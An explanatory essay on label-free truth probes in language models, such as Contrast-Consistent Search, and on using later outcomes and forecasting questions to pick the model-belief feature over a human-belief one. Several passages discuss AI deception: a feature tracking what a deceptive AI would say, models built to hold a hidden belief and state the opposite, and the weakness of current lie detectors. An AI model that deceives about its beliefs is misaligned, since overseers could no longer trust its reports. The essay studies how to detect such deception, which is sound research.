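# Using later outcomes and new experiments to choose among candidate truth features in language models

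## What is a candidate truth feature, and why does one have to be chosen?

Large language models are programs that developers train on huge quantities of text, first to predict what comes next and then, usually, to give answers that human raters approve of. Neither kind of training directly targets truth. A model trained to imitate people will repeat their misconceptions, and it can also get approval for false answers when raters miss the errors. The model may still hold information about which statements are true, since that information helps with prediction. Researchers have therefore tried to read this information from the numbers inside the model rather than from the text it produces.

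Some methods for finding truth features in language models don't need anyone to label statements as true or false. This makes them attractive, but without labels a method can return several internal quantities that all seem to track whether a statement is true. Each of these is a candidate truth feature. One may represent the model's own best estimate of whether the statement is true (the model-belief feature, the one researchers want), and another may represent what people today would say about it (the human-belief feature). The two give the same answers on ordinary questions but differ on questions that people get wrong or cannot answer, where a reliable reading would be most useful. Researchers therefore have to choose a candidate, and one proposal is to wait for outcomes that nobody knew when the candidates were found, then check which candidate got them right.

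### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, each list has 4,096 numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can inspect all of a language model's activations, whereas neuroscientists have to infer from scans what a brain represents.

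A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to label a statement true or false. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add the products, and convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. The probe labels a statement true if its activations lie far along this direction and false if they lie far in the opposite direction.

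Researchers normally feed the model statements labelled true or false and adjust the probe's weights until its verdicts match the labels. One such probe, described in *Understanding Large Language Models*, separated clear truths from clear lies with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of the small open model Llama-3-8B. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) skips this training and uses an average displacement over fifty labelled examples as the direction.

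Labels come from people, though, so there are none for questions nobody can answer, and a probe trained on them learns people's mistakes. Contrast pairs offer a way around this. Each pair is a yes-no question answered both ways, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A researcher can be certain that exactly one of the two statements is true without knowing which.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

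This idea became popular through a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS is now mainly of historical interest, but the later debate and most of its vocabulary came from it.

CCS starts from a set of contrast pairs. Write x⁺ for the "Yes" version of a question and x⁻ for the "No" version. The model processes both, and the researcher records the activations at the last token. The two sets differ in an uninteresting way, since all of one ends in "Yes" and all of the other in "No". To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first set and the average "No" activation from the second. A linear probe then maps each adjusted activation to a probability p that the statement is true, and a search adjusts the probe's weights to make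 the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

L = [p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency term, grows as the probabilities of a statement and its negation move away from summing to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would minimize this term but be useless. The second term, the confidence term, rules out that solution because it is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 in the first example.

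The loss separates statements into two groups, one at each end of the direction, but doesn't determine which group is true. A probe that gives 0.9 to the "Yes" version and 0.1 to the "No" version has a loss of 0.01, and so does its mirror image, which gives 0.1 and 0.9. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which in effect takes one bit of information from the labels. They also described a method that doesn't use labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction ("A and B") must be false and their disjunction ("A or B") true. The group containing the conjunction is therefore the false one. This method works for any candidate that is consistent with the logic of "and" and "or". It doesn't help separate a model's belief from human belief, since human beliefs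 are mostly consistent with that logic too.

Burns and colleagues averaged results over five models and ten sets of questions. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The small gain over asking directly is less interesting than the result of a test with misleading prompts, in which a string of absurd answers preceded each question. For one model, UnifiedQA, these prompts lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS had found something other than what the model would say next.

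It is less clear that the method found the feature because of consistency. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each of the loss's two terms in turn, on five datasets where the full method scored between 87% and 100%. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence term alone, but dropped to between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. They attributed this to the confidence term pulling the probe toward directions along which the activations vary most. The method works because the yes-or-no difference is often one of those directions on contrast pairs. The consistency term, which was meant to capture what is special about truth, therefore contributes less than the confidence term, which finds the feature largely because it is prominent. A feature can be prominent and satisfy both terms without being the model's own belief.

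### Burns's argument that only a few bits are missing

Collin Burns, the paper's first author, saw this problem and argued that it might be manageable. The paper does not claim to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. Burns guessed that the models of the time represented only what a human would say, and that the distinction would matter once models knew things people do not.

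The argument has four steps, each a hypothesis about some future, more capable model. First, the model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. Tracking whether a claim is true and whether people would accept it helps the model predict text much more than tracking what Bill Gates in particular would think of it. Second, researchers can list these features, for instance by finding one with CCS, then searching for another that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Third, one feature on the list is the model's belief. Fourth, picking out that feature takes only a little more information, which researchers can supply without labels.

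The information needed to choose among the candidates is measured in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, two bits among four, and ten bits among 1,024. Burns expected that one to three bits would still be needed and thought that even ten would make little difference. On this view, nearly all of the difficulty is in producing the list of candidates.

The argument depends heavily on the third step, and Burns gave a reason for it. Suppose someone shows a very capable model a series of questions too hard for any human, each with its correct answer, and then one more question. A good predictor should continue with another correct answer, if it has one. To do so, it needs some internal record that the answers so far were correct. Burns estimated a roughly 75–80% chance that this would hold, perhaps after some adjustment to the model. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report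 on eliciting latent knowledge that posed the general problem, thought the odds were better than even but was less persuaded by the reasoning. For Christiano, the question is whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode from the activations than "give whatever answer scores well in training".

Later work makes the third step look harder in one respect. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on one task transferred well to others, which suggests a single feature. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that, for labelled probes, the directions separating correct from incorrect answers on different tasks are approximately at right angles. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that linear truth directions are reliable mainly when the model recalls a fact, and break down when it has to compute and store intermediate results.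 Forecasts rarely consist of recalled facts. If the model's belief about next year's events has a different direction from its belief about capital cities, a list compiled from questions about capital cities may not contain it.

### Burns's confidence test

For the fourth step, Burns proposed a test that uses questions so hard that only the model can answer them. In the simplest case, there are two candidates, the model-belief feature and the human-belief feature. Because people know less than the model, the human-belief feature should give probabilities around 50% on these questions, meaning "don't know", while the model-belief feature should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. The test selects the candidate with the more confident probabilities.

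One reader objected that a simulated human (the "human simulator" of the report on eliciting latent knowledge) could be confident but wrong, especially where people believe they have all the relevant facts but have missed something subtle. Burns agreed that such cases are common, but replied that researchers can choose questions on which people are known to have no opinion. The reader conceded that this might work.

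The reply seems right as far as it goes, but there are two further difficulties, one practical and one of principle. The practical one is that the test needs a probe's answer of 50% to be informative, and the confidence term in CCS penalises that answer. Fabien Roger re-ran the CCS experiments for *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023) and found that the probes were often very overconfident on new questions. A probe that answers 0.4 to everything has a loss of 0.2, and some trained probes did worse than that. Other label-free methods are also overconfident. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found them about as confident on political value judgements as on arithmetic. If such a probe is used to read a human-belief feature, it may never output the 50% that would indicate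 "don't know".

The test is flawed in principle because it checks confidence rather than correctness. It eliminates a hesitant candidate but does not establish that the confident one is right, since a model can represent many confident views that are neither correct nor its own. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a related failure within a single model. Probes trained on a measure of the model's uncertainty could not separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, because models are sometimes confidently wrong.

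Burns also considered a third candidate, a feature representing what a deceptive AI system would say. This system's lies are the answers that differ from what the model believes. If lying takes deliberation, the deceiver's internal representations should predict where those differences occur better than the honest candidate's do, and a researcher could tell the two apart by measuring this. Burns offered the idea as a rough sketch, and it depends on the untested premise that a simulated liar must keep track of its lies.

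### Are the candidates really few?

The list of candidate features may not be as short as assumed so far, because many features can minimize the CCS loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma, Kenton and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary features satisfy the consistency structure of CCS. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, one can define a probe that gives p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the property is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe detects only whether the question mentions a banana. The proof shows only that such a probe exists, and a linear probe may be unable to express it. In the paper's experiments, however, CCS did learn planted properties. For example, about half the probes learned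 the opinions of a fictional anti-capitalist called Alice instead of the truth.

Roger attacked the count directly. After finding one probe, Roger required the next to lie at right angles to it, the third to lie at right angles to both, and continued for twenty rounds. Accuracy hardly fell; for UnifiedQA the second probe scored 91% where the first had scored 92%. Combinations of these probes often worked as well. Since each of the twenty can be in or out of a combination, Roger concluded that picking the right direction takes at least 20 bits, where Burns had hoped for one to three. (Random, untrained probes also reached 75% on average on some easy datasets, with help from the free choice of sign, so a good score is weaker evidence than it looks.)

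Burns replied that the twenty directions might be functionally equivalent, meaning that they classify statements in roughly the same way. Arithmetic partly supports this, because two probes that are each about 91% accurate can disagree on at most about 18% of the test questions. We only need to choose between directions that sometimes disagree, so the number of candidates is the number of distinct answer patterns. But the test questions came from standard benchmarks, which people had already answered. We would expect the model-belief and human-belief features to agree on those questions too, so agreement there doesn't show how much the twenty directions would disagree on questions that nobody can answer yet.

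A model could contain a very large number of candidate truth features. Suppose it stored each of 20 unrelated facts on its own axis, with +1 for asserting the fact and −1 for denying it. Each way of assigning a plus or a minus to the 20 axes would give a direction that treats every statement and its negation as opposites, so there would be 2²⁰ such directions, more than a million. Real models probably do not store facts like this, but they may well store clusters of claims, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects. Each way of recombining the clusters would then be another candidate.

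Farquhar and several co-authors have a different worry. A very capable model would presumably represent many other agents, some as clever as itself and some nearly identical to it except for an error on the point in question, since imagining how the world would look if one were wrong is an ordinary part of reasoning. A feature that tracks such an agent's beliefs would easily pass the confidence test. This doesn't show that the list of candidates is long, and nobody has yet compiled one for a model that clearly knows more than people do. But a method for choosing has to handle more than two candidates, including some that track the beliefs of agents that aren't human.

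### Where labels come back in

Christiano's comment on Burns's argument suggests another source for the missing bits, which is whatever labels already exist. Christiano thought label-free methods are mostly useful for validation. Any method is more likely to work if it also uses the available labels, but one that performs well only with them has probably just fitted them. Christiano was unsure whether to train on consistency and hold the labels back as a check, or to train on the labels and check for consistency.

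The first arrangement suits the present problem. A search for consistency produces the list of candidates, and a few labels that were not used in the search choose one of them. This gives up Burns's hope of finishing without any outside information, but the loss is small if choosing really takes only a few bits, because labels used to choose among a handful of fixed candidates leave far less room for overfitting than labels used to set thousands of weights. We still need labels that are not themselves human opinions, since human opinions would favour the human-belief feature whenever it disagreed with the truth feature.

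### Truth and the model's belief about truth

Even a perfect reading of a model's belief will sometimes be false, because the model will sometimes be wrong. Experiments in this field often blur the difference between what a model believes and what is true. Burns and colleagues set out to find what models know but scored their probes against the correct answers, which measures what a model knows only if it knows all of those answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty (whether the model states what it believes) from accuracy (whether the belief is true), while acknowledging that people dispute whether language models have beliefs at all. Here, "belief" need only mean the model's best estimate.

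Researchers have tried to measure that estimate independently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance it takes consistently across five sampled answers when it is acting as its usual helpful assistant and has no incentive to lie. The study then discards every question the assistant answers falsely. This is reasonable for lie detection, but it leaves only questions on which belief and truth agree. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studies models in which researchers implanted false facts, so belief and truth can differ. If a model believes an implanted fact, a perfect belief probe should label that fact true, and would therefore score zero on it for accuracy.

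Methods for directly checking what a model believes are still weak. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models that hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, and used each model's written reasoning to verify the belief. The performance of every detector based on activations or output probabilities dropped sharply on these models, and Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

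Outcomes test whether a candidate tracks the truth, so concluding that the best predictor is the model's belief requires a further assumption, that the model's own best estimate is more accurate than anything else on the list. This is plausible for a model that contains more knowledge than people have. On a subject where people are the better judges, the same procedure would pick the human-belief feature.

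### Scoring a forecast

If even the right candidate makes errors, a single miss cannot rule it out. When a model correctly gives each of many events a 70% chance, about three in ten of them will not happen. Counting hits and misses ignores the probabilities the model assigned, so the test has to score those probabilities.

Two scores are standard. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose seven of ten events happen, and one candidate gave every event a 70% chance, another gave 95%, and a third gave 50%.

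| Forecast for each event | Right side of 50% | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 of 10 | −0.61 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 7 of 10 | −0.93 | 0.27 |
| 50% | (takes no side) | −0.69 | 0.25 |

The first two candidates have the same number of hits and misses. Both scores rank the 70% candidate first and the 95% candidate last, behind the shrug, because they penalize the 95% candidate's three misses so heavily.

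Both scores also reward honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected log score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is largest when p = q. The expected Brier score is smallest at the same point, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat certainty. A forecast of 100% for something that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a log score of minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset.

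Burns and colleagues reported only the accuracy of their probes and listed calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, among the improvements still to make. An uncalibrated model-belief feature could score worse than a well-calibrated human-belief feature because its probabilities are too extreme, even if it carries more information about what is true. Anyone who scores candidates by their probabilities has to put those probabilities on a comparable scale before the answers are known.

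The answers can come from later outcomes. Another reader of Burns's argument suggested collecting scientific statements that are still undecided but likely to be settled soon, and using CCS to predict how they will turn out. The same would work for elections, clinical trials, or measurements that a laboratory has made but not yet released. Human opinion doesn't determine what a trial will find, and nobody can have fitted a candidate to a result that does not exist yet. If two candidates disagree about enough such questions, the outcomes will eventually supply the bits of information that consistency does not.

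## Does a prediction that comes true later count for more than a fact already known?

Why wait for later outcomes when people already know the answers to many questions? Philosophers of science have debated a general version of this question since the nineteenth century. They say that a hypothesis accommodates evidence if someone designed it to fit that evidence, and predicts evidence if it fits without having been designed to. Predictivism is the view that predicted evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than accommodated evidence does. A probe accommodates the labels used to set its weights, and predicts the answers to questions not used to build or choose it.

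### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientists to give them any weight. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He explained that it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it, whereas people who build one to fit the data may have none. The earlier hypothesis is then better supported only because of that other reason, so a mere guess gains no support from being made before the data were seen.

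Whewell claimed too much. Douglas and Magnus point out in *State of the field* that Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of planetary orbits, correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the location of the asteroid belt but failed for Neptune. Keynes's explanation seems right, but it helps little with probes, because researchers rarely have an independent reason to expect that one direction in a model's activations, rather than another, represents what the model believes. They have to choose between directions almost entirely on evidence from questions and answers.

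### What makes evidence new

Karl Popper wanted theories to predict facts that nobody yet knew. This criterion, called temporal novelty, oddly makes the strength of evidence depend on when someone happened to observe it. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it with general relativity. Many philosophers still count it as a successful prediction because it seemingly played no role in constructing the theory. Their criterion is use-novelty, which requires that the evidence played no part in building or choosing the hypothesis. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, follows most recent writers in preferring this criterion.

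Use-novelty is hard to verify, though, since a theorist who knows a result may tailor a theory to it without noticing. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, argues that this gives temporal novelty a value of its own, because nobody can build a theory around evidence that nobody has. The same argument applies to probes. A researcher who has seen the answers to a benchmark may settle on a layer or a way of wording the questions partly because it gave good results. A freeze date, on which the model, the probes and the questions all become final, rules this out if every outcome comes later. (Schindler also surveyed 492 scientists. Most natural scientists preferred evidence that was unknown when the theory appeared, and social scientists did not, which tells us about their attitudes rather than about who is right.)

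Predictivists also disagree about whether prediction is valuable in itself. Strong predictivists think it is, but they have to explain why the order matters when the hypothesis and the evidence have the same content whichever came first. Weak predictivists think successful prediction is a sign of some other factor that makes a hypothesis credible, and most of the current debate is about what that factor is. If weak predictivists are right, prediction matters less when we can examine that factor directly. Researchers who train probes are better placed to do this than historians of science, because they can record everything they tried.

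### Maher's coin tosses

One answer is that prediction is a sign of a reliable method. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defended this view with a thought experiment. One subject watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, reads the results back, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, the last of them heads, and the first 99 tosses come out exactly as written. The people Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of about one half in the first case and close to one in the second.

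Write H for the claim that all 100 calls are right, E for the results of the first 99 tosses, M_H for the fact that the subject's method produced H, and O for the fact that the method had E to work with. Maher's thesis is then

P(H | M_H, E, not O) > P(H | M_H, E, O)

Suppose the method is either perfectly reliable or no better than guessing. The difference between the two subjects comes from r, the probability that the method is reliable given everything seen so far. H is certain if the method is reliable and has a 50% chance if it is guessing, so the probability of H is r + (1 − r)/2, which rises with r. Suppose we initially think that one person in a billion can foresee coin tosses. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability 1/2⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰, so after the predictor's success the odds favour a reliable method by more than 10²⁰ to one. Anybody can read back a list of known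 results, so for the other subject r stays at one in a billion.

The inequality holds only under certain assumptions, which Maher sets out. It fails if we already know how reliable the method is, because a successful prediction then can't change our estimate of its reliability. It can also fail if the decision to show the subject the results is itself informative. For example, an experimenter might toss the coin 100 times in secret and reveal the first 99 results only if the 100th was heads.

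Maher uses the periodic table as an example. Mendeleev's table of 1871 covered 62 elements and left gaps for undiscovered ones. After chemists discovered two of the missing elements, they became much more confident that a third existed. Going from 62 elements to 64 adds very little data, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions impressed them. Historians still dispute this, and Douglas and Magnus think it is unclear how much the predictions, rather than the table's fit with known chemistry, persuaded people.

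For a probe, the method is the procedure that produced it, including the choice of layer and training questions. Correct answers to new questions are evidence that the procedure finds something real. But Maher's simple version covers only perfect methods and random ones, which leaves out the main rival here, a procedure that reliably finds the human-belief feature. That procedure will also do well on new questions, as long as people know the answers.

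### Lange's reply and White's archer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the 99 results alternate between heads and tails. Whether the subject saw the results in advance then makes little difference, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concluded that the original example isn't really about prediction. An apparently random list of results is an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims in which the truth of some gives no reason to believe the rest. If someone writes down such a list in advance and it keeps coming true, we start to suspect that something connects the entries.

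Some candidate truth features could be arbitrary conjunctions. In the imagined model with 20 unrelated facts on separate axes, a candidate's having the right sign on 19 of them is no evidence about its sign on the twentieth. A human-belief feature's answers, however, have a common source, so its success on some questions does support its answers to others of the same kind. Lange's test can therefore help us dismiss a direction that someone has assembled to fit the labels, but we can't use it to determine whether a unified candidate tracks truth or opinion.

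Roger White compares the theorist to an archer. If a theory fits data it was not designed to fit, that is evidence that the theorist's way of choosing theories aims reliably at the truth. If the theory was designed to fit, the design already explains the fit. White thinks that prediction keeps this advantage even for a fully informed observer, because nobody can see exactly how reliable our instruments and principles of reasoning are. This is certainly true of probes, since a researcher can publish every line of code for a search through a model's activations and still not know why the search returns one direction rather than another.

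### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest a more mundane explanation based on overfitting. A hypothesis overfits when it follows accidents in the data too closely, which makes it do badly on new data. On their view, accommodation is a bad method only when it has no safeguard against this. They imagine Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who uses all of the data from the start. Penny's success is a reason to think that her theory overfits less, unless we can inspect both theories and work out how much each one overfits. In that case, she deserves no extra credit.

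One way of working this out is the Akaike Information Criterion, which takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Consider a linear probe with 4,096 weights, enough for GPT-J, and 1,000 labelled statements. With more weights than statements, the probe can usually reproduce every label, even if the labels are random. Its total log score is then close to 0, so its Akaike score is about −4,096. Giving 50% to every statement uses no adjustable weights and scores 1,000 × log 0.5, or about −693, which is the better score. This is only an illustration, because the formula is unreliable with so many weights and so few statements. Douglas and Magnus stress that the criterion rests on assumptions it cannot check, and that successful predictions are one way of checking them.

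Lee (2011), in *Hitchcock and Sober on Weak Predictivism*, objects to inferring Penny's method from her success. That inference depends on two likelihood inequalities (claims that an observation is more probable on one hypothesis than on another), and Lee finds no good reason to believe the second inequality. This is a serious problem when we have to guess how a theorist worked, but less so for probes, because researchers can measure overfitting by comparing a probe's score on its training questions with its score on new ones.

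John Worrall also emphasizes adjustable parameters. Worrall (2013), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Maher's account is at best a less well-formulated version of his own. His standard example is the wave theory of light, which does not by itself specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark fringes in an experiment, but the fringes support that value only if there is independent reason to accept the wave theory.

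The sign of a CCS probe is a parameter of this kind. Labels can show which end of a direction means "true" only if the direction already tracks truth. Leaving the sign open also makes a lucky fit more likely. Random guessing matches ten yes-or-no answers with probability 1 in 1,024, but if the researcher may reverse all ten guesses afterwards, the probability doubles to 1 in 512.

### Severe tests

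Deborah Mayo thinks the real issue is how severe a test was. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (2014), she says that data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and if so good a fit would have been very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Use-novelty often accompanies severity, but neither guarantees the other.

Ronald Giere argued that evidence cannot support a hypothesis built to fit it, because the fit was guaranteed. In Mayo's counterexample, someone averages the SAT scores of one class and hypothesizes that the class average is that number. This method produces a hypothesis that fits the scores whatever they are, but a false hypothesis about the average would not fit them. The scores therefore test the hypothesis as severely as possible, even though they were also used to construct it.

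Hitchcock and Sober complained that Mayo applied one standard to the SAT scores and another to researchers who hunt through data for correlations. Mayo (2008) replied in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts* that we should ask how often the rule that produced the hypothesis leads to error. Averaging a complete list of scores almost never gives the wrong average. But suppose a rule checks 20 unrelated factors and reports any correlation strong enough to arise by chance only 5% of the time. Even when none of the correlations is real, this rule reports at least one about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

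New evidence can also be a weak test. If every candidate gives the same answer to a question about next year, the outcome won't help to choose between them. Mayo also insists that a severe test must cover all the ways a hypothesis could be false. The eclipse measurements of 1919, which agreed better with Einstein than with Newton, severely tested Einstein's claim about the bending of light, but not the whole of general relativity. Similarly, a probe that beats chance by a wide margin has passed a severe test of whether it carries information about the answers. But if the human-belief feature would have done equally well, the result is little evidence that the probe reads the model's belief.

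### One lucky candidate in 1,024

Suppose a search produces 1,024 unrelated candidates, each of which answers yes-or-no questions no better than a coin toss. The probability that a given candidate fits ten known answers is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average one candidate will fit all ten, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If a researcher then gives that candidate ten more questions, the probability that it fits those as well is again 1 in 1,024. If the search had also produced a candidate that is always right, it would be tied with about one of the guessing candidates after the first ten questions, and the next ten would almost certainly rule that one out.

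It makes no difference here whether anybody already knew the second set of answers. If the researcher had used twenty known answers from the start, the expected number of lucky candidates would have been 1,024/2²⁰, the same 1 in 1,024. So when the list of candidates is fixed and its length is known, Keynes is right that timing adds nothing. Fresh questions are valuable when we don't know how long the list was, perhaps because the researchers tried many variants without counting them, or because they adjusted thousands of weights.

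Future outcomes don't protect against luck if we use them to search for a candidate. If all 1,024 guessers answer ten questions about next year, one of them on average will get everything right. Douglas and Magnus describe Eric Barnes's similar variation on Maher's example, in which a whole community forecasts coin tosses. If the community is large enough, someone with a perfect record may just have been lucky. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that in science generally, successful new predictions are an unreliable sign of truth when many competitors are trying to make them. It is still legitimate to use outcomes to choose a candidate, but its score on those outcomes will tend to be too high, so we need another batch to find out how accurate it is.

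Real candidate truth features are related, which makes lucky fits rarer, because candidates that always answer alike count only once. If the 1,024 guessers fell into eight groups with identical answers within each group, the chance that any of them fitted ten answers would be below 1%. But the relatedness also makes wrong candidates much harder to eliminate, because they are wrong only occasionally. A human-belief feature that is right on 90% of questions, with independent errors, has a 35% chance of getting ten right (0.9¹⁰) and the same chance with the next ten. A fresh batch of ten would expose a lucky guesser 999 times in 1,000, but this candidate only about two times in three. Asking more questions of the same kind helps slowly. Disagreement questions, on which two candidates give different answers, are more efficient.

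### How a fresh test gets used up

A set of test questions is use-novel only until someone acts on the results. Suppose a researcher scores a probe on ten new questions, tries a different layer, scores it again and keeps the change if the score went up. Each choice made this way uses some information about the answers, even though the probe's weights were never trained on the questions.

In the extreme case, the researcher reverses the probe's answer to one question at a time and learns only whether the score rose or fell. After doing this for ten questions, the researcher knows all ten answers and can write a rule that reproduces them without tracking truth at all. A researcher who keeps whatever raises the score is doing the same thing less efficiently, even without meaning to. Each report of "better" or "worse" can lead to either of two next probes, so ten reports can lead to as many as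 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different final probes. In the worst case, a researcher who has trained only eleven probes runs the same risk of a high score by chance as one who picked the best of 1,024.

The number of times researchers look at the results therefore matters, as well as the number of candidates. The simplest precaution is to settle every choice in advance and score each candidate once. If that is impractical, researchers can keep count of how often they look, reveal less each time (such as only whether a probe passed a threshold set beforehand), or keep a last batch of questions that they open only after they stop making changes. One advantage of questions about the future is that nobody can see the answers early. But once researchers revise their probes in response to a resolved batch, that batch has become training data, and the revised probes need a new freeze date and new questions.

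### A fresh question can still have a biased answer

Any test set that nobody has used to train or choose a probe provides use-novelty, even if it consists of old trivia questions. Such a test set is enough to expose an overfitted probe, but it does not remove the bias of human answers toward the human-belief feature.

Suppose researchers hold back 100 questions for a test, and the answer key contains five mistakes that most people would make. A human-belief feature that shares those mistakes scores 100, while a candidate that is right about everything scores 95. The researchers would pick the wrong one, however carefully they had kept the answers hidden. Correcting the five mistakes would fix this test, but people can only correct mistakes they have noticed. A candidate that tracked the opinion of the best-informed people would still match every corrected answer.

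Facts that nobody knew when the candidates were fixed avoid this bias, but predictivism doesn't explain why that matters. Maher, White, and Hitchcock and Sober all ask how a hypothesis came to fit the data. They assume that the data are not a product of one of the rival hypotheses, but human labels may be. So predictivism gives us a reason to hold questions back, but the reason to wait for unknown facts is that we are trying to separate these particular rivals.

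Dellsén finds that facts already known have an advantage in trustworthiness. Scientists who have announced a hypothesis may be tempted to manipulate new data to suit it, whereas nobody can have faked old data to support a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Researchers with a favourite probe could face the same temptation if they had any influence over how a question turned out. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using measurements that an instrument recorded before anyone built the candidates, and that stay sealed until after the freeze date. Nobody can then fit a probe to the results or adjust the measurements to favour a probe, and the answers don't depend on anyone's opinion.

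## Which observations can settle the choice, and how is the test run?

An observation can help choose between candidate truth features if it was unknown at the freeze date, the candidates disagree about it, the model has some basis for predicting it, and the process that records it does not depend on any candidate. Sealed data count as unknown even if their holder has seen the answers.

Probes take little compute to run, so researchers can test every candidate on thousands of draft questions and keep those on which the candidates disagree. This is legitimate because the selection uses the candidates' answers and not the outcomes. But a probe's random errors also cause disagreements, so a candidate will probably look somewhat worse on these questions than on questions in general.

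The test needs outcomes that the model has some basis for predicting. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested a forecasting system on ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions. On a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to every question scores 50, the system scored 90.7 on questions from the prediction site Manifold but 49.6 on whether a share price would rise. So if one candidate beats another on share prices, the difference is almost certainly due to luck.

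This condition and the disagreement condition are hard to satisfy together. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the results of 405 tasks drawn from recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models were right about 20% of the time, whether or not they had judged the outcome predictable. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they considered least predictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. Experts are better than the models at picking out foreseeable results, but a human-belief feature will usually get those right too. The most useful questions are ones where the model's training text contains the evidence but people have not yet combined it.

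The last condition rules out questions like "Will a panel of economists call the policy a success?", because the panel's opinion is close to what a human-belief feature represents. It also rules out events that someone might cause or prevent after reading a candidate's forecast.

### Three places to find outcomes

Forecasting questions are the largest source of observations. They come from sites such as Metaculus, where volunteers forecast events, and Polymarket, where people bet on them. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) collects 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions, each with at least 100 forecasts. Such forecasts directly record what people believed, so researchers can use them to check which candidate is the human-belief feature. The final forecast before a question resolves is too late for this, since by then people have seen news that the model has not. The 500 questions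 in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) include the market's probability on a freeze date, which is a fairer comparison.

Language models can write many more questions from news articles. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a model draft three questions and their answers from each of 248,321 articles. Filters kept 52,183 of the 744,963 drafts. *FutureSim* (2026) started from more than 10,000 articles and kept only 330 questions. The answers were already public when the models wrote the questions, so the answers are new only to a model whose knowledge cutoff came before they were published.

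A test with a freeze date needs questions written before their outcomes are known. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, produced such questions in under a week. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, all about events due to be settled between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Careful checking takes the most time, since a person needed 13 minutes on average to resolve one question.

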